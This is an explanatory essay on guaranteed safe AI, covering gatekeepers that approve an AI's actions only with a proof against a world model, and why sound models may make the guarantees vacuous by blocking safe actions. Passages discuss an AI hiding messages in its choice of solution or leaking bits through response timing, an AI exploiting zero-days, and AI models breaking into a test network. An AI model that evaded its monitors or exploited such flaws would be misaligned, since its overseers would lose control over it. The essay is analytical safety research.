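# Vacuous safety guarantees: when cautious world models approve almost nothing

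## Checking an AI's actions against a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. A separate system uses a mathematical model of the world to predict the consequences of each action the AI proposes, and approves the action only if there is a proof that serious harm is unlikely. The model has to account for whatever its builders don't know. Critics object that in most real settings this uncertainty would be so great that almost no useful action could be approved. The guarantees would then be vacuous, meaning correct but useless.

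*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework, starting from the limits of testing. Developers test an AI system before release by asking it questions and having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to become safer, as bridges did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

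### Three parts and a gatekeeper

The first part of the framework is the world model, a mathematical description of what may happen in the world after each possible action of the AI. The framework needs one because most safety properties concern outcomes. A proof about the AI alone can show that a certain input never produces a certain output, but whether the output hurts somebody depends on things outside the computer. Formally, a world model is a function m that takes a state of the world s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions, m(s, a), over the next state and the AI's next observation. If the set holds a single distribution, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. A world model only has to describe the effects that bear on safety, not the whole world.

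The next component is the safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British funding programme built on the idea, gives an example. The example compares two runs of the world model with the same random events, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000. Defining "harm" is itself hard, and Dalrymple and colleagues spend many pages on it, but even a perfect definition would not solve the problem of vacuous guarantees.

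Finally, the verifier checks whether an action meets the specification relative to the world model. It can also check a policy, the whole rule by which the AI chooses its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The lowest level offers no quantitative guarantee, the middle levels use increasingly systematic automated testing, and the highest level produces proofs short enough for a person to read. At level 9, the verifier reports a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability within the model is no higher than this bound. An untrusted AI may write the proof. Because a proof is easier to check than to find, people need to trust only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

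Dalrymple calls the whole checking system between an AI and the world a gatekeeper. It can certify a policy once, before deployment, or check every action just before it takes effect. The second arrangement is easier to follow in an example.

Suppose an AI manages a large battery on an electricity grid and proposes to charge it at full power for the next hour. The specification says the cells must not exceed 60 degrees, and it tolerates a probability of violation of at most θ, here 1 in 10,000. The gatekeeper feeds the proposed action and the battery's present state into the world model. According to the model, the cooling pump fails in one such hour out of 50,000, and after a failure any temperature is possible. While the pump runs, the cells stay below 50 degrees. The cells can overheat only if the pump fails, so the verifier proves that even in the worst case the model allows, the probability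 of harm is at most 1 in 50,000. This is below θ, so the gatekeeper approves the command. It would have blocked the command if the bound had been above θ or if the verifier had not found a proof in time.

### Soundness and completeness

The battery model gives only an upper bound on the temperature. A thermometer in the cells might read 43.2 degrees when the model gives "below 50 degrees". The bound is less informative than the reading but just as true, and it is enough to prove that the temperature stays within a limit of 60 degrees. Because a model can be accurate without being exact, Dalrymple and colleagues do not require precise predictions from it.

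In logic, a method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. A sound gatekeeper never approves an action that breaks the specification, and a complete one approves every action that keeps to it. A gatekeeper can easily be sound without being complete, for example by blocking every command.

People who check computer programs have long drawn this distinction. Patrick Cousot helped found abstract interpretation, the theory of proving facts about a program by analyzing a simplified version of it. His *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws every possible run of a program as a curve and the errors as a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves, so it can miss one that enters the zone. A sound proof uses a region that contains all the curves and some extra space. If the region stays clear of the zone, so does every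 curve. If the region overlaps the zone, a real run may go wrong there. It may also be that only the extra space overlaps, which Cousot calls a false alarm.

False alarms are a persistent drawback of sound analysis. In Cousot's illustration, a region that records only the minimum and maximum of each variable is too coarse to prove a property that holds. A finer region often removes a given false alarm, but it usually takes more computation. No automatic method removes all false alarms for all programs, because the underlying questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every one of them correctly.

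A world model built in this way is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. The gap between the bound it yields and the true value is its *looseness*, which can suddenly make the bound useless. If the battery's limit is lowered from 60 degrees to 45, the cells still reach only 43.2 degrees, so charging is as harmless as before. But the model allows any temperature below 50 while the pump runs, including 47, and doesn't specify how likely 47 is. In the worst case it allows, the cells are certain to pass the limit, so the bound on the probability of harm jumps from 1 in 50,000 to 1 and the gatekeeper blocks a safe command. A better verifier would not help, because no proof can rule out an outcome that the model allows.

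### Two kinds of uncertainty

The battery model handles its two unknowns differently. The pump failure has a probability, while the temperature has only a range.

The same difference arises when a traveller has a flight to catch. The operator's records show that her train to the airport runs late one day in twenty, which would make her miss the plane. She also can't leave until a new neighbour returns her suitcase, and she has no idea whether he is punctual. Her uncertainty about the train is *probabilistic*, which Dalrymple and colleagues also call Bayesian. Her uncertainty about the neighbour is *nondeterministic*, also called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, because she knows the possibilities (he comes in time, or he does not) but has no probabilities for them. Her chance of missing the flight is 0.05 if he comes in time and 1 if he does not. She can say only that the chance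 lies somewhere between those figures, and a plan that has to be safe whatever the neighbour does must assume it is 1.

A model with probabilities alone would need a probability for the neighbour. Someone would have to guess it, and the guarantee would be only as good as the guess. A model with possibilities alone would reject every itinerary, because trains sometimes run late and a missed flight would always be possible. This is the reason to combine both in one model, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and Dalrymple's plan for the British programme propose. The formal definition allows this by having m(s, a) return a *set* of distributions (a credal set, in one common version). Each distribution assigns probabilities to outcomes, but the model assigns none to the distributions themselves.

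In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings and colleagues (2023) make a related criticism of the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. In this model, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability. They argue that it captures chance well enough but does not deal robustly with what the modeller doesn't know.

People are the most important part of the world to model nondeterministically. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. The verifier then doesn't need to predict what a person will do, as long as the set includes it.

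The same reasoning explains why their definition says the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate them. A proof about a model applies to the world only if the model allows everything that can actually happen. Their formal condition for a sound abstraction applies to each step the real system takes. The resulting state, described in the model's coarser terms, must be among those the model allows when it starts from a coarse description of the original state. If this holds at every step, the real system cannot leave the region that the proof covers.

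But the words "if feasible" mean the definition also allows world models that nobody has shown to over-approximate anything. A guarantee from such a model holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### From no model to a model verified against physics

How much anyone can rely on a world model depends on how it is made. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of making one by how much safety each would give if it worked.

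| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the design of the AI |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose inner workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
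| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | Nothing; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write adequate models by hand for systems whose surroundings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues put such work at level 4 or 5. They accept that writing models by hand may fail for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. The model would then have to come from machine learning, for instance from language models that write probabilistic programs, and many learning methods are confidently wrong in situations unlike their training data.

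Learned simulators have become good at prediction, but Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that this does not by itself move them up the scale. A model may learn from data that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety argument for a self-driving car must state how the risk changes when visibility gets worse, under which assumptions, and within what bounds. Current learned models often leave these out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that can also be formally analyzed, and points to early results where researchers could measure how far a learned abstraction departs from its environment. A verifier can use a measured error, because the model can then add a margin of that size.

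Level 4 requires a proof of soundness. Dalrymple and colleagues call it very ambitious, mainly because it would take immense computation. Even with that computation, physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Those facts have to come from observation, and the model has to allow for what remains uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, likewise describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct.

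At the top of the scale, a specification must hold in every possible world, so it does not rely on any assumption about the world that could be wrong. This level suits properties that do not depend on the surroundings, such as a sorting program always returning its list in order. It does not work for the battery, because in some possible worlds the cells catch fire whatever the AI does. The scale ranks models by the safety they would give, which indicates little about how much they would let an AI do. A single system may mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

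Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can and should include uncertainty about itself. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how reliable the model is. This answers the worry that guarantees would be false, but raises the worry that they would be vacuous.

A world model that errs only on the side of caution can always be made sound by adding more possibilities to it. But the gatekeeper approves an action only if it is safe under every possibility in the model, so each addition can remove actions from the approved set and can never add one.

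## What makes a safety guarantee vacuous

A sound guarantee is vacuous if its bound is trivial or if it leaves the AI nothing worthwhile to do. To make this exact, let M be the set of probability distributions that the world model allows, with θ again the tolerance for harm. An action is *admissible* if its worst-case probability of harm is at most θ. The gatekeeper can approve only actions in the admissible set

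A(M) = { a : sup over P in M of P(harm | a) ≤ θ }.

Here "sup" (supremum) means the highest probability of harm under any distribution in M, or the value the probabilities approach if there is no highest one.

The proof that extra possibilities never enlarge this set takes two lines. Suppose M′ contains every distribution in M and perhaps others.

1. The supremum over a larger set is at least as high, so every action's worst case under M′ is at least as bad as its worst case under M.
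2. If an action's worst case under M′ is at most θ, its worst case under M is too, so A(M′) is contained in A(M).

Adding distributions doesn't always shrink the set of approved actions, since distributions under which every action is harmless remove none. But a single distribution that puts an action's probability of harm above θ removes that action, however far-fetched the distribution is.

### A power line and its forecast

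Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The forecast is that other customers will draw 80 MW in the next hour, and an AI that runs a factory requests x MW more. The specification limits the total to 100 MW. The model allows the forecast to be wrong by up to e MW in either direction and gives no probabilities within that range. Other customers may therefore draw as much as 80 + e MW, so the request is admissible only if 80 + e + x ≤ 100, or x ≤ 20 − e.

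With an error of ±5 MW, the gatekeeper can approve up to 15 MW. With ±15 MW it can approve up to 5 MW, and with ±20 MW it can approve only a request for 0 MW. With ±25 MW it can't approve even x = 0, because the other customers might draw 105 MW on their own. A more generous θ would not help, because the model gives only a range, which makes the worst-case probability of an overload either 0 or 1.

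If the forecast turns out to be exactly right, the AI could safely have taken 20 MW in every one of these cases.

### Trivial bounds, empty sets and empty promises

With the ±25 forecast, the verifier can prove only that the probability of an overload is at most 1, which is true of any event.

A bound can be informative but too loose to get an action approved. If the verifier proves that an action causes harm with probability at most 0.01, a gatekeeper with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 will still block it. When every action except perhaps doing nothing is blocked for this reason, the guarantee is vacuous in the way that matters most for a gatekeeper, even though none of the bounds is trivial.

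Vacuity has an older meaning in model checking, the automatic checking of a system's design against a logical formula. A typical formula requires that every request is eventually acknowledged. As *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains, a system that never makes a request satisfies this formula vacuously. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this antecedent failure and points out that such a system would still pass if any other formula replaced the acknowledgement. This suggests testing for vacuity by replacing the acknowledgement with a formula that is always false and running the check again. If the system still passes, it never makes a request.

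Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuous passes, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents. There is no equivalent test for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work.

The problem in model checking, where a system passes too easily, can occur together with the problem on the power line, where nothing passes. For example, a gatekeeper that never lets the AI draw power will have a perfect record on the rule "if the AI is drawing power when a warning arrives, it must cut back within a minute", because the rule never applies.

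Only refusals of actions that would in fact have been safe count as evidence that a guarantee is vacuous. If the AI asks for 30 MW, even a perfect forecast gives a total of 110 MW, and the gatekeeper should refuse. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of vacuity, since the AI may be proposing dangerous actions.

A gatekeeper may block some harmless actions because of the specification rather than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as a rule that the AI must have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Even with a perfect world model, a gatekeeper enforcing that rule would block many harmless actions.

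### When doing nothing is not safe either

With the ±25 forecast, every action fails the specification, including doing nothing, which engineers often treat as the safe default. The gatekeeper then has nothing to approve, and the line may overload anyway. A similar problem arises when an AI is already steering a vehicle, because cutting off its commands may cause a crash.

The specification in Dalrymple's plan avoids this because it counts only the harm the AI adds compared with doing nothing. Inaction has zero probability of adding harm under every distribution in the model, so it is always admissible and the set is never empty.

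It may contain nothing else, though. With the ±25 forecast, other customers might draw exactly 100 MW, and then any extra demand would overload a line that would otherwise have held, so every request above zero stays blocked. The new specification permits doing nothing, but the AI is no more useful than before.

The relative rule also requires less of the AI. Suppose the factory has a battery that can supply 5 MW to the other customers, which would make x = −5. Under the original rule, the AI would have to supply at least 5 MW, because 80 + 25 − 5 = 100. Under the relative rule, it may leave the battery unused and let the line overload, since the overload would have happened without the AI.

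### Measuring the loss

The bound divided by the true probability of harm is the most direct measure of looseness, but on its own it is a poor guide to usefulness. If the true probability is 1 in a billion and the bound is 1 in a million, the bound is a thousand times the true probability, but a gatekeeper with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 still approves the action. If the true probability is 1 in 12,000 and the bound is 1 in 9,000, the bound is only a third too high, but the same gatekeeper blocks the action even though its true probability of harm is within the tolerance.

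Another measure is the share of truly safe actions that the gatekeeper admits. If the forecast is right, every request from 0 to 20 MW is safe. The gatekeeper admits 75% of that range with an error of ±5 MW, 25% with ±15 MW and none with ±25 MW. This measure treats all actions as equally valuable, which they rarely are. A factory that needs only 4 MW can operate as usual under the ±15 model, but one whose only worthwhile job takes 18 MW can't run it even under the ±5 model.

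The best measure is therefore probably the reward lost, meaning how much less the AI achieves than it would with a checker that had access to the truth. Such a checker exists only in simulation, so researchers have measured the reward lost to a Bayesian guardrail in a simulated world. Dalrymple's plan uses a rougher measure. Dalrymple argues that safety makes no difference unless people accept the safe system as a substitute for less safe ones, and hopes that systems with guarantees can deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

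### Bounds that stopped being vacuous

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn from examples, had a similar problem for years. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on how often a trained program will make mistakes on new examples, given its mistakes on the training examples. For large neural networks, the standard bounds were often above 100%.

These bounds depend on how many different functions a network could represent, and have to hold for whichever one it learns. A network with more adjustable numbers (parameters) than training examples may be able to memorize all its examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Networks that learn from real data usually do much better, but the bound also has to cover a network that only memorizes.

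*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives nonvacuous bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images. With that many images, the standard bounds are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer.

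They used a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which depends on the training error and on how far the learned parameters have moved from a distribution fixed in advance. They added random noise to each parameter of a trained network, then adjusted the parameters and the amount of noise to make the bound as low as possible. The bound is lower for a network that works well despite the noise, because such a network doesn't depend on precise parameter values. Their bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the noisy networks erred on about 3% of test images. The bounds were five or six times too high, but they were low enough to prove that the networks had learned something. When the researchers gave the training images random labels, the bound was 135%, which was reasonable because that network did no better than chance on new images.

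Later work on language models mostly relies on compression. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a simple bound that shows why it works. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data − error on training data ≤ √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2m ],

where m is the number of examples and P(h) is the weight that the learned function h received before anyone saw the data. If a function with a description k bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, then ln 1/P(h) is about 0.69k. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 80 bits adds about 5 percentage points to the training error. A million parameters stored at 16 bits each would add more than 2,000 points. The two descriptions might even be of the same function, so a bound can be vacuous only because nobody has found a short enough description.

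According to Finzi and colleagues, the first non-vacuous bounds for language models required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which badly hurt their performance. This was partly because each document counted as one example, and language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi and colleagues build on a later method that counts each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example, and they also account for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case, the model's average loss is about 2 nats (a unit of information) per token, and their method adds about 1.8, giving a bound of about 3.8. That bound is not vacuous, because it is far below the loss of about 11 that random guessing would give.

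The amount of data alone can determine whether a guarantee is vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 20.11 bits for the small language model GPT-2 with 32,000 calibration samples, which is worse than the 15.62 bits of random guessing. With 200,000 samples, the bound for the same model fell to 14.84 bits.

Compression has since become much less damaging. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters that learned by trial and error to solve mathematics, programming and other problems. The bound depends only on the final model, so they first trained a teacher without limiting its size, then trained a student to imitate it using a tiny set of adjustments to the original model. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's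 accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy, and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. Beating the original model is a stricter test than beating random guessing, because it shows that the training helped. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a model in a length that doesn't depend on its number of parameters, and their bounds get tighter as models grow.

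The closest case to a gatekeeper is in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), where the judges are language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. Lamb and colleagues adapt an existing judge and count only the bits needed to describe their changes, because the original model was fixed before they drew the data. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the changes can take as few as 80 bits. They obtain non-vacuous and often tight bounds for five judges on four benchmarks.

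Researchers improved the bounds by applying different penalties to different functions, finding short descriptions of the functions that networks actually learn, and using more data. They did this without building smaller networks or ruling out functions that memorize the training data. World models might improve in the same way if their developers can show from data which possibilities should get less weight.

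There are two obstacles to applying this to a gatekeeper. The first is that a gatekeeper's error tolerance is much smaller. An error rate of a few percent may be acceptable for a judge, but it is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000. A bound that low would take about 585,000 labelled examples, even with an 80-bit description and no errors on the training data.

Second, the bounds assume new data will come from the same source as the old. Zhu and colleagues say theirs fail when the domain shifts, unless labelled data from the new domain are available. Lamb and colleagues' bound holds only while the model being supervised, its instructions and the mix of user prompts stay the same, and they have to recompute it if any of these changes. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. A sound world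 model has to allow for those situations too, with no past data to narrow them down.

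## The argument that sound models of open settings approve almost nothing

Critics argue that outside a few well-understood fields, a sound world model will be too cautious to be useful. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the framework, which she helped write. Zac Hatfield-Dodds commented under the post that it is "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. He is not hostile to proofs about programs. He maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users and was offered co-authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

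In an earlier talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds said that using a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches the world well enough. He would rather have researchers list the dangers directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

His comment doesn't spell out why sound models would be vacuous, but the case for that view has three premises:

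1. A sound model must include every relevant possibility that nobody can rule out.
2. In an open setting, nearly every useful action might lead to harm in some way that nobody can rule out.
3. The verifier judges each action by the worst case in the model.

The conclusion is that the gatekeeper approves almost nothing useful in open settings. An open setting here is one where the modeller can't list in advance everything that might affect the outcome, such as a city street or a conversation.

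The argument has a gap. The battery's gatekeeper approved a command that might have led to harm, because the probability of harm was low enough. Critics therefore need a stronger second premise, that for nearly every useful action nobody can show that the probability of harm is below the tolerance. The conclusion then follows, and a defender has to reject one of the premises.

The stronger premise is most plausible for actions with no track record. If an action causes no harm in n independent trials under the same conditions, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability of harm is below about 3/n. Showing that an action meets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless trials. A pump manufacturer can run that many, but an AI that negotiates contracts can't, because every negotiation is different.

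### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Ammann's main reply is that it is often enough to show that some quantity stays below a limit, as it was for the battery's temperature. Andrew Dickson, a critic she quotes, had argued that proofs about the physical world would need detailed and complete data on its starting state. Ammann answers that this is true for a deterministic model, in which each starting state leads to exactly one outcome, but a model that works with ranges can start from a range of possible states.

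This is right when there is such a quantity. Nobody needs to track the water molecules in a 1,000-litre tank to prove that it won't overflow if only 800 litres ever enter it. Proving that a persuasive email is harmless is much harder, because nobody knows of a quantity that stays below some limit whenever an email is harmless.

Ammann also gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but as Ammann says, the model's error has no certified limit. She would use a monitor to detect departures from the model, a remedy that critics also dispute. The example shows that a simple model can be useful, but the critics deny that a model of an open setting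 can be both useful and sound. A sound version of this model would need a margin for everything the rubber might do, and the wider the margin, the fewer shots the engineers could prove would land on the table.

Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and the critics largely agree. She and the critics disagree about how much valuable work lies in the better-understood fields, which Ammann thinks is more than people expect. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of near-future AI when arguing that it is important, though he grants that these are often different advocates.

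### People as sets of possible behaviours

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to model people as sets of possible behaviours works well where something physical limits what people can do. If a breaker limits each of a thousand customers to 10 kilowatts, together they can't draw more than 10 megawatts, however they choose to use electricity.

It works less well on a street. Suppose a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared without delay, and a pedestrian beside the road may run into its path at any moment, at up to 3 metres per second. To be certain that its front won't hit the pedestrian, the car must always be able either to stop in time or to get past first. A car with speed v and braking rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop, and without braking it covers that distance in v/2b seconds. If the pedestrian needs t seconds to reach the car's path, v can be at most 2bt. That limit is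 about 34 km/h if the pedestrian is 2 metres from the path, and about 8 km/h if they are half a metre away.

Drivers pass people on narrow pavements much faster than that, because pedestrians almost never run out without looking. A bare set of behaviours cannot express "almost never". The modeller can remove running out from the set, which makes the model unsound, or find a defensible probability for it.

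Ammann says the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their differences. For example, a grid operator can forecast the demand of a million homes far better than the demand of one. But the forecast fails if many people act alike for a reason the model leaves out, such as the influence of an AI that talks to millions of people.

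The hardest case is an AI that influences people's minds. Ammann wants the framework to cover systems that may be unsafe to deal with directly because they could exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on programs that write programs, asked her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if the plan was to use such systems only for tasks where people can prove a solution correct and unique.

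The idea of unique solutions comes from Ammann's answer to the problem of hidden messages. An AI that can choose among many acceptable designs could encode a message in its choice. If only one solution is proven to meet the specification, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit.

Another commenter turned this into the sketch the sceptic had asked for. The commenter proposed assuming that people are safe from any manipulation shorter than N bits, letting each use of the AI convey at most one bit, and limiting the number of uses to N. This is an over-approximation because it covers every possible short message, and it needs no theory of how minds work. But nobody knows a safe value of N, and the commenter pointed out that an AI might leak extra bits through the time or energy it takes to answer.

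The one-bit rule would also be so restrictive that an AI could give the only correct solution to a problem but couldn't hold a conversation. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 300-word reply carries more than a thousand bits.

### What a dangerous AI would have to predict

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. If an AI can do that, they reason, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models of it.

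This is partly right. If a plan to shut down an electricity grid would work almost every time, then the grid's response to that plan is predictable. But an attacker needs to know much less than a verifier, just as a burglar needs to find only one unlocked window while a guard who certifies the building has to know about all of them. The attacker can also adjust the plan along the way, whereas a proof made in advance has to cover everything that might happen. And the AI's knowledge may be in a neural network that nobody can read, so it wouldn't give people a model they could check.

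Their broader reply is that the objection would rule out every approach to AI safety, because every approach relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model just makes those beliefs explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

That is a good answer to people who want a guarantee but think they can get one without a world model. It doesn't answer the objection that the guarantee is vacuous. Developers who test a chatbot for months and then release it may be taking a risk they haven't measured, but they have a working chatbot. Uncertainty weakens the evidence behind every safety method, but it only stops the AI from acting if the method requires proof for the worst case.

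A defender could drop that requirement. Besides sound bounds, Ammann lists a weaker kind of guarantee, an estimate that would converge on a correct bound given enough computation. Such an estimate needn't be vacuous, and the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows it. But at any given moment it may be too low, because the computation hasn't yet covered some way for things to go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues criticize testing for a similar weakness.

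### Software with unknown flaws

A zero-day is a security flaw that a program's maintainers don't know about. An AI that manages a company's servers might exploit one, so a sound model of ordinary software has to include that possibility.

In an online discussion of conservative world models, one defender proposed dealing with this problem during training. Whenever the model can't rule out with high confidence that an action exploits a zero-day, the training process would reject the action and penalize the AI. The AI should then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The defender admitted that the AI must also do critical work, since a sponge would be enough if safety were the only requirement. The defender also said it was wide open how much people could ask of the AI.

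To guarantee that a single action is safe, the verifier only has to show that the action is very unlikely to exploit any flaw in the software. A standard command to restart a server might pass this test, while 200 lines of new code probably wouldn't. A sceptic in the same discussion had assumed that the verifier would have to prove that the software contains no zero-day. The sceptic agreed that judging a single action was easier, but guessed that no foreseeable method could do it for useful actions with few enough false alarms.

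Tests in 2026 showed that this is a real possibility. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had not planted any route into the network, and its design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, according to the institute's longer report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

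The conditions favoured the attackers, so the results don't give a success rate for real, defended networks. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The results still show that a reviewed design can contain routes that an AI will find.

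The models carried out a complicated plan with complete reliability, yet the people who built the network had no model of the network that included the route the plan used. This also weakens the argument that dangerous AI implies a predictable world.

Evidence from real products also supports this argument. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models look for zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top "Elite" class. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

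All these tests measured what AI models can do when they try to break in, not the probability that an AI doing ordinary maintenance would exploit a flaw. Without evidence for an upper limit on that probability, a sound world model has to allow high values, so the gatekeeper blocks the work.

One solution is to change the software instead of the model. Ammann points to seL4, an operating-system core with a full formal proof, and to an American military research programme that showed such proofs could eliminate exploitable bugs. If a proof covers every possible input, the modeller can remove the zero-day from the list of possibilities and the model stays sound. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, commented under Ammann's post that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can get in only through the digital channels the designers intended. Covering physical attacks also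 requires a model of the device.

Ammann wrote in 2025 that this work had been highly labour-intensive. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, so the work should take less labour, but a gatekeeper can't delay its decisions until there is a proof for every program that an AI might encounter on the internet.

### Screening viruses by how they enter cells

Engineers can't rebuild the human body to make it easier to verify. In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds criticized an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, which he read as requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He called this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in the comments that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler, in which a safety board would list the allowed sequences and the machines would make only those.

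Such a list treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. A laboratory that orders only standard sequences would hardly notice, but a researcher with a new design couldn't get it made until the board approved it.

Ammann proposes a finer rule. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone, so a checker would model how each protein in the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus enter, it can't infect a human. Dickson had claimed that nobody can predict a virus's effects without simulating an entire body. Ammann replies that such a simulation is needed to predict how often a patient will cough, but not to show that there will be no infection.

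Under this rule, the checker would approve some new sequences with almost no information about the rest of the body, because infection depends on one narrow step that people can study separately. Nobody has found a similar step that all the harm from a persuasive email depends on.

Ammann acknowledges that the rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so a more precise model of cell entry wouldn't clear them. The checker would have to model what the viruses do inside the cells, which is the biology the rule was designed to avoid predicting.

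To get around this, she suggests developing an antibody against each protein that could help a virus enter cells, and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. Hospitals would need to be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would look for the threats in the environment. Ammann says this is too hard at present. It would also no longer guarantee that an approved sequence can't infect anyone, only that doctors would have a treatment, which helps if it arrives in time.

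The original rule is also limited as a safety guarantee, since it covers infection but not, for example, a gene that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin. And it is sound only if the checker treats every doubtful pair of proteins as dangerous. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, there are 30,000 pairs to check. If the calculation is inconclusive for one harmless pair in a thousand, about 30 pairs remain in doubt, and the checker blocks the virus even if it couldn't infect anyone.

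## How bounds widen with time horizon and number of variables

An action may cause harm long after the AI takes it, so a verifier often has to follow the consequences through many steps. A model whose bounds are slightly loose over one step can be useless over a hundred, because each step starts from the loose bounds of the step before. Engineers who verify aircraft controllers and robots know this problem well. They usually have the equations of motion, so they can tell how much of a bound's growth comes from the physical system and how much from their method of calculation.

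### Following a whole set of states

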